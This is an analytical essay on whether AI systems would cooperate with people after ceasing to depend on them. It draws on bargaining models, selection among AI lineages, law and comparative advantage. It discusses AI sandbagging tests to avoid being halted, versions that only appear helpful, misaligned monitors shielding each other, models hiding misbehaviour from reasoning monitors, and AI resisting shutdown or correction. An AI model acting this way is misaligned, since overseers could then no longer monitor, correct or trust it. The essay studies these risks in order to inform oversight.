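Even when an AI has a large need for human work, individual workers can have very little leverage. Suppose an AI needs an input worth 50 to it, and either of two identical groups can supply it. Each group had a payoff of 10 before AI and would get 4 without a deal. If the first asks for 20, the second can win the work by asking for 19. They undercut each other until one accepts 4. Both groups then end up with 4, less than the 10 they had before AI, however much the AI needs the input.

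This result, Theorem 8, changes what we should conclude from the withdrawal test, in which we consider what would happen if *all* people stopped helping. Lee thinks AI might need millions of people for a long time. Even if he is right, an electrician who refuses to work has no leverage if another electrician will take the job. Those millions of people would have leverage only if enough of them could refuse together.

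A supplier with no rival, such as ASML with its chip-printing machines, is in a much better position. But the benefit would go to whoever controlled ASML, not necessarily to humanity as a whole.

Mohseni illustrates this with a small group that controls what the AI needs and makes up 5% of the population. This group stays above its baseline until *θ* passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap depends on the assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the small group on both, they would need no alignment when *θ* is 0.5. Theorem 8 gives a reason to expect them to have less power, since they can replace one another.

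People could therefore be better off on average than before AI, even if most of them were worse off. Whether the small group shared its gains would depend on how much it cared about everyone else, or on whether others had leverage over it.

### Using leverage while it lasts

Mohseni proposes six ways to use the period in which people still have leverage. The first is to monitor how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is. The headcounts and sealed-plant tests described earlier would help. But if people planned to halt AI once it became too independent, a capable system might deliberately let a sealed plant fail, for the same reason it might do badly on a test of ability.

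A related proposal is to avoid basing decisions about halting on capability alone, since doing so gives every capable system a reason to hide what it can do. People could also require evidence of alignment, though it would have to be hard to fake. Better detection would help with both rules, because hiding stops being worthwhile once it is likely enough to fail.

Mohseni also wants people to keep the ability to harm AI's interests, because this is the only leverage they would have left once AI stopped needing them. Saklakov's model suggests that, to do this safely, people should make it as clear as they can that they will use this power only against AI that misbehaves, so that other systems have less reason to remove it.

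Another proposal, from Mohseni, is that governments should treat control of computing power as a question of who benefits, as well as one of safety. If they limit the supply of advanced chips for safety reasons, they might end up giving great leverage to a few companies or officials. A further proposal, to make sure that misaligned versions of AI lose more than they gain, concerns competition among AI systems rather than bargaining with people.

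The last of the six is to build ways of holding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. This directly addresses the commitment problem but is the hardest to carry out, because it has to bind a system that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces the terms. The terms also depend on how much bargaining power people have when they negotiate, so they can expect to get less the longer they wait.

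## Which AI systems spread as human help matters less

In bargaining models, an AI is a planner that compares keeping a deal with breaking it. But people are always copying, modifying and retiring AI systems, and the versions that leave the most copies will come to dominate whether or not any of them plans anything. If helping people slows a version's growth, its share will shrink as versions that don't help spread faster, even though nobody intends this. Lo and Zhao, in a draft dated November 2026, work out when helpful versions could spread anyway.

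### Lineages that fail together

In the model, a lineage is a set of AI copies that follow the same inherited policy, such as the copies in one model family. The copies share weights and infrastructure, and each uses a fixed amount of computing power. Time passes in cycles of training and deployment that last from three months to a year.

In a normal cycle, each copy earns resources, such as revenue, that it can spend on new copies. A self-directed copy spends them all this way, while a helpful copy uses a fraction *c* to do something useful for people, such as public-health work. The model's measure of alignment is *f*, the share of a lineage's copies that help, whatever their motives.

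In a fraction *p* of cycles, a shock such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown hits every copy in the lineage at once. Copies then survive only if they are restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, people never make a mistake, and if *s* is 1/2, they do no better than chance. A lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself.

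### Why helping can act as insurance

Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people never make mistakes, and the lineage can't repair itself. A lineage with no helping copies grows fastest until the first shock, when it dies out because nobody restores it. If every copy helps, the lineage comes through shocks best, but it leaves 10% fewer copies in every normal cycle, and these losses compound. The table compares lineages of equal starting size after 100 cycles with two shocks.

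| Share of copies that help | Size of the lineage (largest = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 68 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 100% | 0.6 |

Lineages that help a little do best because they pay a small premium in normal times and always have some copies that people will restore. To find the best share, note that the number of copies left after a shock is proportional to *f*, while growth in a normal cycle is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

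*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

This is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, which is 0.20 in the example.

The insurance works only because people direct their help to the copies that helped them. Suppose instead that helpful copies make people richer, and people respond by building 5% more hardware for every lineage. For every copy that a self-directed copy left before, it now leaves 1.05, and a helpful one leaves 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. Both have gained, but the helpful copy is still 10% behind because every lineage shares the benefit equally.

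### The favoured share

When people make mistakes and lineages can partly repair themselves, the share that selection favours is

*f\** = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/*r*,

where *r* = 2*s* − 1. Here *h*<sub>A</sub> is the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies after a shock, and *h*<sub>H</sub> is people's capacity to restore the copies they choose. If the result is below 0 the share is 0, and if it is above 1 the share is 1.

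The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. The term containing 1 − *s* subtracts the help that people give by mistake to copies that did nothing for them. The term containing *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-repair as a fraction of human capacity | Favoured share |
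|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.86 | 0 | almost 0 |

Once a lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of people's capacity to repair it, selection no longer favours helping people, however well they target their repairs. At that point, people could still restore about five times as many copies as the lineage could. Even when a lineage can't repair itself, selection favours helping people only if they judge correctly more than about 86% of the time.

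These figures assume that people help only after a shock. People could also reward helpful copies in normal times, and if those rewards cover the cost of helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps. Lo and Zhao give the condition as *rB* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough. Much of what people now give AI systems comes in normal times, as fees and new hardware, so the figures probably understate the incentive people could provide. But fees add to that incentive only if they go to systems that benefit people, and customers may be paying for something else.

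### How lineages come to need less help

A lineage could spend resources on its own backups and repair systems instead of on helping people. Selection then favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. Suppose people are 95% accurate and can restore one copy for each copy they choose. Helping then uses 0.10 of a copy's normal output and gains it an average of 0.9 more restored copies after a shock, or 9 per unit of output. The lineage does best by only helping people if a unit spent on self-repair gains less than 9, and by only spending on repair if it gains more.

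This switch is sudden. When shocks occur in 5% of cycles, the favoured share drops from about 0.45 just below the threshold to zero just above it. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore end the advantage of helping, with little warning from earlier trends. The population would change more slowly, because self-reliant versions would first have to outgrow the others.

Dependence can also weaken without any improvement in technology, because a growing number of copies may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Suppose people can restore 10,000 copies after a shock, while a lineage can restore one in every 100 of its own. If there are 100,000 copies, people can restore one in ten, which is ten times the lineage's own capacity. With perfect targeting and the same costs and shocks as in the table, the favoured share is then about 0.10. It falls to zero at roughly 204,000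 copies.

Whether this loss is permanent depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without human help. If a population restores only 1% of its copies after each shock but has an average of 49 normal cycles for every shock, growth of about 10% per normal cycle is enough for it to recover. If it grows more slowly without help, shocks keep reducing it to a size at which people's help matters, and the advantage of helping can return.

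Dilution describes technicians' help and spare parts well, because a technician who is repairing one machine can't repair another at the same time. A software patch isn't diluted, since it can restore a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as shared among AI systems when they study how human and AI numbers affect each other.

### Who pays for the checking

Someone has to make the effort to find out which AI systems are really helping. If the benefits go to everyone, people who skip the checking get them too. Targeting is then a *public good*, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed to it.

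Lo and Zhao compare people who target their help with people who help indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, people who target their help do worse because only they spend effort on checking, and targeting dies out. If people who target their help keep some benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

That critical number could be high. In the earlier example without self-repair, suppose careful people judge correctly 95% of the time and everyone else chooses at random. Careful people would have to make about 79% of the decisions before selection favoured any help. Below that level, careful people would gain nothing even from a benefit reserved for them, because there would be no helpful AI to provide it.

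The model treats careful checking as a trait people inherit, so it changes over generations. Real people can imitate a successful neighbour within a year, and a government can tax everyone to pay for checking. The free-rider problem is familiar and plausible, but the claim that selection among people will eliminate targeting is much less plausible. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result.

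### When some help isn't enough

Selection could favour some help for people, but not enough for them to survive. In the model, helpful copies raise human population growth, self-directed copies lower it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more common relative to people. If each self-directed copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, the two effects balance when a third of copies are helpful.

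With perfect targeting and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, the favoured share was only 0.10. If AI's influence can grow without limit, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero, even though some AI copies keep helping throughout.

A lineage that can't restore itself shrinks when people decline, because they can restore fewer copies after each shock. Fewer copies do less harm, so people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers then can't shrink steadily to zero, provided that people's capacity to restore copies falls to zero as their numbers do and that AI's influence on human growth has a limit. In one of their simulations, only 20% of copies help, below the 32% that people need. People decline, the AI population collapses, people recover, and then the AI population grows again.

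Full dependence can protect people from extinction even when it doesn't produce enough help for them to thrive, and no AI has to foresee the danger. But the model assumes that a human population can recover from any size, however small. A real population reduced to a few scattered groups might not recover, so the proof is less reassuring than it first seems.

When AI systems can do much of their own repair, the outcome can depend on luck. In simulations where a larger human population can restore more copies, people and AI are in a kind of race. Human growth makes helping more worthwhile, while AI growth makes too little help more harmful. In 52% of 1,000 runs with the same starting point but different random shocks, the share of helpful copies reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one run where people won, five shocks hit AI in the first human generation, compared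 with a single shock in a run where they lost. Frequent early failures slowed AI's growth and gave people more time.

### How much weight the model can bear

Nobody knows realistic values for most of these quantities. *p* is particularly uncertain because there is no record of failures severe enough to destroy every copy that people didn't restore. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

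They also tried 400,000 combinations of values, all without self-repair and with help only after shocks. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of them, and enough for human survival in only 2.4%. The figure for human survival rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent shocks, help that used fewer resources, more accurate targeting and a lower required share all at once. It was 36.4% with the original ranges and a reward in normal times worth 20% of a copy's usual output. The results show which quantities matter, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a good outcome is.

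A more basic difficulty is the assumption that copies in a lineage choose independently whether to help, so some can help while others are self-directed in the same cycle. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. If they all acted the same way in each cycle, a lineage couldn't spread its risk, and selection would almost always favour either full help or none. In the original example, full help would win only if people's accuracy was above about 99.4%, even for a lineage that couldn't repair itself.

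The model also often assumes that the favoured version takes over immediately. When Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems spread, the average helpful share was still at least 0.87 over the first human generation (50 cycles). The share typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its long-run level, depending on the settings, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. Change would be faster if people stopped targeting altogether. If helping reduced a version's spread by 5% per cycle, a fully helpful version would shrink to about 8% of its former size relative to a self-directed rival in 50 cycles (0.95⁵⁰). Even so, developers can redesign an AI model in far less time, so their choices could easily outweigh this kind of selection.

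The model also leaves out strategic behavior by AI systems. A capable AI might anticipate what people will reward or influence the institutions that judge it, which would make targeting harder than a fixed error rate implies.

### Punishing versions that don't help

People could also reduce the spread of versions that don't help them. Mohseni's Theorem 7 gives the size of penalty required if AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x*<sub>a</sub> of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. A rare misaligned variant spreads if

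*σq* < *x*<sub>a</sub>.

Suppose aligned variants leave people a quarter of their resources, and monitors take half the resources of any misaligned variant they catch. If monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. If they catch 40%, the penalty is 0.2 and misaligned variants take over. The penalty could also be a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it.

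The same monitors may fail if they are drawn from the AI population they monitor, because misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. In the example with 80% detection, misaligned variants still die out if they start below 37.5% of the population. Above that level, there are too few honest monitors to stop them from taking over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

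One very generous AI doesn't solve the problem. In a related result, several AIs give resources to people and grow in proportion to what they keep. The generous ones grow more slowly, while those that care less rely on the others to give. If any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to their pre-AI baseline or below. Mohseni also added selection to the illustrative path from the bargaining model. With fast selection, people's average payoff fell below the baseline 29% of the way along the path, compared with 75% without selection. The exact figures depend on invented rates, but the variants that cared less about people did have an advantage that the bargaining model had left out.

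In Theorem 7, heavier penalties always work better, because monitors never punish an aligned variant by mistake. Lo and Zhao allow such mistakes, and also allow an AI to appear helpful or to spread through channels that people don't control. Suppose helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, appearing helpful reduces it by 15%, escaping control reduces it by 20%, and people misjudge one case in ten. Penalties that remove between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth then favour real help. Weaker penalties favour openly self-directed copies. Stronger penalties favour copies that only appear helpful, because these have given up growth to avoid being misjudged, while some copies that really help are still penalised.

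Training experiments provide some evidence that this can happen. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This happened within training, not through competition between lineages, but in both cases the pressure acts on what evaluators can see.

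### Breeding or natural selection

The broader worry about selection among AI systems comes mainly from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI agents may persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in how well variants spread, and inheritance of those differences, and AI development has all three. Competition between companies and countries pushes people to use the most effective agents and give them more autonomy. In nature, altruism can evolve between relatives or partners who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AI far more capable than they are.

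In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by choosing which ones have pups. The philosophers argue that current AI development is more like domestication, because people decide which systems to build, release and retire. They define domestication as control of reproduction, a narrower definition than Zeder's that excludes most village dogs but currently includes nearly all AI systems.

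AI evolution also differs from natural selection in that developers borrow ideas from rival models, which tangles lines of descent, and can redesign a system from scratch instead of waiting for small improvements to accumulate. Because so much of the change comes from design, selection has less influence.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The result depends on what people want from the dogs or AI systems they select, and on how well they can recognise it.

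A competitive market doesn't have to favour dangerous products either. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers wanted safety, regulators required it, and accidents damaged airlines' reputations. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

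But plane crashes are hard to miss, so the market's targeting accuracy, in Lo and Zhao's terms, was high. AI may lack this advantage. An AI that slowly made its users less able to manage without it might never cause an obvious accident, and customers might keep paying for it. Boudry and Friederich concede that modern AI is unusually opaque and has too many uses for regulators to list every way it could fail, but they reply that people bred animals successfully for centuries without understanding genetics. That reply is fair when the trait is visible, as aggression in a dog usually is, but weaker for traits that an AI can hide.

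They also answer the problem of hidden traits by arguing that an AI that deceives its developers to protect itself must already be somewhat selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. But the versions that merely appear helpful in Lo and Zhao's model don't need a prior wish to survive. If variation produces a version that scores well without helping, and evaluators can't tell the difference, that version will spread.

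Part of the dispute is about what "selfish" means. For Boudry and Friederich, an AI is selfish if its own survival or reproduction is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. By this broader definition, an AI that helps developers build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish, even if it is doing what they asked. The domestication argument is a good reason to doubt that markets will breed AI with an instinct to dominate, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will favour systems that gradually reduce people's control.

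The domestication view should hold as long as people decide which systems spread, can tell which ones serve them, and reward those systems enough to cover the cost. Hendrycks's forecast becomes more plausible if any of these conditions fails. For example, companies might keep full legal control of their models but choose among them only by profit. The profitable models would then spread, whether or not they were good for people.

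Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems began copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. They compare this to domestic animals going feral, and expect many generations of such competition to produce AI that seeks dominance and resists being switched off. They add that advanced AI might instead plan its own evolution, since a system much more intelligent than people would have little reason to leave its successors to blind selection. Selection would then be deliberate again, but an AI would choose the traits, and people would benefit only if those traits were good for them.

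## Other grounds for cooperation once dependence has ended

Premise 3 removes only the incentive to cooperate that came from need. An AI that could run its own mines, factories and power stations might still gain from trading with people, obey laws that protected them, want nothing they have, or care about them. None of these grounds for cooperation requires the AI to depend on people, but each has its own conditions.

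### Trade with a party that is worse at everything

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. His argument relies on *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by doing it.

Smith imagines an AI with a fixed amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour, but has no more valuable way to spend it. Together they produce $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor sits idle, but $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient. So it pays to hire the doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at her job.

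This works only while computing power is scarce enough that using it for one task means giving up another. One reader objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that cheaper AI would also make society richer, which would raise demand for AI's most valuable uses. Using AI for anything else would still mean giving up some of those uses.

But a gain from trade may be too small to cover what a person needs to live. In the example, nobody would pay the doctor more than $200 an hour. Suppose her food, home and energy cost $50 for each hour she works, so she lives well. Then suppose AI could earn $300 from the same land and energy, and its owners bid the price up to $300. The AI is still more valuable in other work than in seeing patients, so the doctor keeps her comparative advantage, but her pay no longer covers her needs.

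*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that most of the gains could go to the owners of capital. Smith accepts the exception for land and energy. He thinks motor vehicles replaced horses mainly because horses took up urban land and people's time, which had more profitable uses. He also mentions the Colorado River, where agricultural businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. In a preface to a later repost, he writes that the real economic danger of AI is that it could take too much land and energy, and he favours some legal limit on data centres.

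Smith also gives a reason why such a limit may be unnecessary. The cost of a chip plant has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. So something other than energy must be holding back computing power, and people don't need chip-making equipment to live. This is good evidence about the chip industry today, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines build the chip plants, because the remaining limits would then be land, energy and materials, which people also need. So comparative advantage protects people least when AI has stopped needing them.

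Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day demand to own itself. His hopeful case would look weaker if electricity and land became the main limits on computing power and their prices rose faster than wages.

### Whether people could trade with ants

People who hope that AI will trade with humanity often hear the reply "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this reply is mistaken about why people don't trade with them. Grace (2023) lists many jobs that ants could do for people but that nobody can force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing away other insects and carrying glue into cracks.

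She also estimates what hiring ants would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, so they might work for $5. Judging by how fast some ants strip a carcass, a colony that size could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but unless they are far off, ants could do work worth paying for.

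Grace concludes that communication is the obstacle to trading with ants. People can't tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise. AI will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle won't apply. The two sides also wouldn't need to understand each other fully. Even if people could tell ants only that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both would gain. Honeyguides and honey-hunters already cooperate with very little shared understanding.

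Communication isn't enough to make a stronger party bargain with a weaker one. People can tell dogs what they want and reward them for obeying, but they seldom bargain with them. They own the dogs and breed from the ones that obey. A stronger party that can control, reshape or replace the weaker one doesn't have to trade with it, even when the weaker one is useful.

The simplest bargain, in which the weaker party gets out of the way, also has a low maximum price. If an AI wanted a valley and could clear it by force at a cost of 5 units, it would pay the people living there at most 5 units to leave, however much they needed the valley. That maximum would fall as force became cheaper.

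Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, whereas ants can do things that people can't. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful. This is plausible, but during that period AI would still gain something from people's work. For trade to continue after that, an AI would have to need fewer resources to make agreements with people than to push them aside. Researchers could look for early signs by giving AI agents a budget and seeing whether they pay people or weaker systems for cooperation that they could get by pressure or trickery.

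### Living on property under a shared law

People could live on what they own even if nobody wanted their work. A landowner would gain as AI bid up the price of land, provided the AI couldn't take it.

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to move to. A worker would want a country where people valued her skills and didn't rob her, and wouldn't much mind how they answered a survey about their values. A pensioner would care less whether anyone valued her skills, but would still need to be safe from theft. Hanson thinks people would be like the worker until robots became vastly more capable than people, and like the pensioner after that.

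Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights fits the earlier stage. They compare it with economic ties between countries, which tend to promote peace because trade is worth far more than war. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett describes an AI whose only goal is to acquire paperclips. If it had roughly human abilities, stealing them would put it at risk of being switched off. With legal rights, it could earn money and buy more paperclips than it could safely steal.

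A critic in the comments on Barnett's post replies that such an AI would look for ways around the law wherever the line was drawn. An AI without property rights would gain by secretly acquiring property, and one with them might gain by secretly starting a pandemic. Suppose people's deaths would double its wealth, and it has a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average it would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it would take the risk. Rights give the AI more to lose but don't make it more likely to get caught, and it would hold back only if the chance of that were above 50%.

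Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most capable AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans", in a passage that Mohseni quotes. When a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, one of them answered that this depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. This answer faces the same difficulty as Smith's argument. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that the same rights would also improve economic outcomes, at a time when AI workers might speed up progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Greater wealth would make peace more valuable, but an AI that could produce all of it alone would not need to keep the peace with people.

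For the later stage, Hanson relies on the robots' need for law among themselves. If they use the same law with people as with each other, they will respect people's savings too. In a very rich world, even modest savings could pay for a comfortable retirement. A commenter asks why, if developers can make robots value obeying the law, they shouldn't also give them other good values. This is a fair challenge, because an AI trained to obey laws that protect people is already partly aligned.

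### Who would enforce the law

Hanson's argument is stronger if AI systems would uphold the law for selfish reasons. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how this could work by treating law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A gang that robs a weaker party then has to face everyone else. People would be safe as long as most of the power in society stayed on the side of the law, even if they held none of it.

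The essay gives two reasons why uncaring AI systems might keep cooperating. First, plotting is dangerous because a plotter has to recruit a majority before anyone reports the plot. Second, a successful robbery sets a precedent. Those who take part are left in a smaller group, and some of them could be robbed next.

Suppose AI systems own 99% of all wealth and people own 1%. If the AI systems seized people's property and shared it among themselves, each would become about 1% richer. But if the precedent raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, that AI would lose on average. So a small risk to themselves could deter the AI systems, and the less people owned, the smaller the risk needed to deter them.

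Barnett suggests a related reason for cooperation. People have norms against harming the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves, and today's AI systems could one day be weak compared with newer ones. These systems might therefore support a norm against harming less capable agents. The norm would work like a pension scheme, in which each generation pays for the one before because it expects the next to do the same. An AI that expected to keep upgrading itself would have less reason to support it.

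A precedent of robbing people matters to AI systems only if they think they could be robbed next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between people and AI could remove that fear. If every AI understood that the robbery would stop at that line, none would be threatened by it. A clear line would also make plotting easier, because each AI could guess which side the others would take. The essay therefore recommends one legal system for everyone and many kinds of robots and human–robot combinations, so that no obvious line exists. That advice would be hard to follow completely, since an AI could probably still tell which parties had nothing to offer.

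AI systems might also coordinate more easily than people. Barnett's critic points out that many copies could have identical goals and communicate very quickly. The critic adds that human law works partly because most people, including most police officers and judges, want to follow the norms around them. The essay accepts that compassion and conformity may help keep law stable among people. It suggests checking how societies treat groups that many people would happily rob, such as hated minorities. Its author, who hasn't studied this closely, has the impression that these groups fare badly but still better than they would without law.

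According to Mohseni, once people can't enforce the law, it is enforced either by another AI, whose care for people then matters, or by a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment. The essay describes another possibility, in which AI systems protect people only because they want the same protection themselves. Other AI systems would be growing more capable too, so the losses they can impose on an AI needn't shrink relative to what it can produce, unlike the losses people can impose.

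This possibility requires many AI systems of similar power, none able to defeat the rest, and no easy way for them to agree to make people their only victims. Researchers could look for both conditions in experiments where several AI agents own property alongside a weaker party. It would be a bad sign if the agents regularly joined forces to rob that party but kept trading honestly with one another.

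### An AI with no use for what people have

Barnett also argues that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier, but there would be less reason to do it. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never obstruct anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them. An AI that dominated the economy would likewise have little to fear from people, and so little reason to attack them.

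This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would attack people because they might shut it down, as in Saklakov's model. But an AI could also harm people because it wanted what they had. Hunter-gatherers lost most of the world's fertile land because farmers wanted to use it, and their weakness made it easier to take.

Suppose an AI loses 10 units to people's interference, would gain 5 from their land, and would lose 30 by removing them. It leaves them alone because the 15 it would gain is less than the 30 it would lose. Later, people have too little influence to interfere, but the AI would lose only 1 by removing them. The land is still worth 5, so the AI takes it. Barnett is right that the AI no longer has a motive to stop people's interference, but people are in more danger than before because the AI would lose so much less by removing them. They would be safe only if the land had become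 worth less than 1 to the AI.

That could happen if the AI had modest goals, or if it could get energy and materials more easily elsewhere, perhaps in space. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without using what they have, and that economic growth would make people easier to satisfy. But he argues that technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount. The AI could outbid people for these resources without having to attack anyone, as in the example of the doctor.

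Barnett considers the objection that people could end up like wild animals, which often die because people clear forests rather than because anyone sees them as a threat. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate, plan and organise, which would make them easier than animals to include in an AI-run society. But an AI that did not care about people would still need a reason to make even a small effort to include them. Barnett adds that people might enhance themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. This might help those who chose it, but it would do little for people who wanted to go on living as they do now.

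Barnett also believes that even if AI systems extorted money from people, people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more. He acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view. Mohseni's results show why it needs a defence, since a weak party can end up with less than it had before even when the total grows.

An AI's modest goals might also not be enough if people want more than food and comfort. Mohseni shows that people who value being able to correct an AI will be better off than before AI only if it cares enough to accept correction. An AI that wanted very little might still refuse to let anyone change its goals.

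This ground for cooperation therefore depends on what AI systems want and on what they compete with people for. Researchers could give an agent a much larger budget than its task requires and see whether it leaves the rest unspent. Barnett's view would look stronger if new power plants and data centres went mostly to places that nobody lived in or farmed, rather than displacing homes and crops.

### An AI that cares about people

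An AI that cared about people might help them even when doing so set back its other goals. Mohseni reports that Geoffrey Hinton argues AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. A mother looks after her baby even though it can't pay her, punish her or go elsewhere, and her survival doesn't depend on it. The comparison is a strong counterexample to the view that a powerful party will help a weak one only out of need.

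Mothers evolved to care for their babies because babies carry their mothers' genes, and mothers who cared for them left more descendants. In Roberts's terms, a mother has a stake in her child. AI has no such evolutionary history to give it a stake in people, so developers would have to train it to care, without knowing how long that care would last. A mother's care also involves a great deal of control, which most people accept because children grow up. People under an AI's care might never reach a point where they could decide for themselves.

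The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a different kind of care, which would leave people with more control. In the passage that Mohseni quotes, Russell describes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences but which is unsure what they are. Such a machine "will defer to human control actions", for instance by letting people switch it off.

An AI can do better by asking a person before it acts if that person knows something it doesn't. Suppose an AI is considering a plan that has a 60% chance of benefiting people by 10 and a 40% chance of harming them by 10. If it goes ahead without asking, people gain 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If it first asks someone who always judges correctly, that person approves the plan only when it is good, so people gain 6 on average.

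Asking still helps if the person judges correctly only 70% of the time. People then gain 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2 from good plans the person approves and lose 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 from bad ones, for a net gain of 3. But if the AI becomes 90% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 8 and asking the same person is worth 6, so the AI stops asking. People are better off if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood what they want, they have lost the chance to correct it.

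Russell's machine could therefore defer to people without depending on them for chips, power or repair, as long as it remained uncertain and they judged well enough. It would also have to care about their preferences, because an AI with other goals might ask people what they thought and then ignore the answer.

Training could also make an AI care about the wrong thing. Mohseni shows that if an AI cares about a measurable substitute for people's welfare, its real alignment is lower than it appears. For example, an AI that cared about satisfaction scores might try to raise them without improving anyone's life.

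A chatbot's friendly tone is weak evidence of care, because the system gives up nothing to produce it. Better evidence would come from cases where an AI gave up something it otherwise pursued in order to help people, with no reason to expect a reward. Even then, researchers would have to check whether a model that gave up something small would also give up something large.

### Training AI as people train dogs

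One philosophical proposal is to domesticate AI agents instead of trying to make them moral. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong, but it lacks *moral agency*, which includes the ability to question rules and help decide what they should be. On this proposal, AI agents are in the same position. Training can keep them within human rules, and people should remain responsible for the agents' actions, as owners are for their dogs'. Society should ban any kind of agent that nobody could keep safely, as it bans some dangerous animals.

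The rules would also depend on the agent, its users and its setting. A robot caring for patients with dementia, for example, would need stricter rules than one in a factory, because its users would be more vulnerable and might come to rely on it.

Boudry and Friederich use domestication to predict how AI will evolve, whereas this proposal uses it as a guide to how people should treat AI. The proposal doesn't strictly require AI to depend on people. Dog owners often train with food because the dog wants it and they can withhold it, but developers can change a model's weights directly, whether or not the model needs anything from them. Developers need control, meaning the power to train an agent, restrict it and retire it if it goes wrong. They could in principle keep that power over an AI capable of running its own supply chain, if they had built in a way to stop it.

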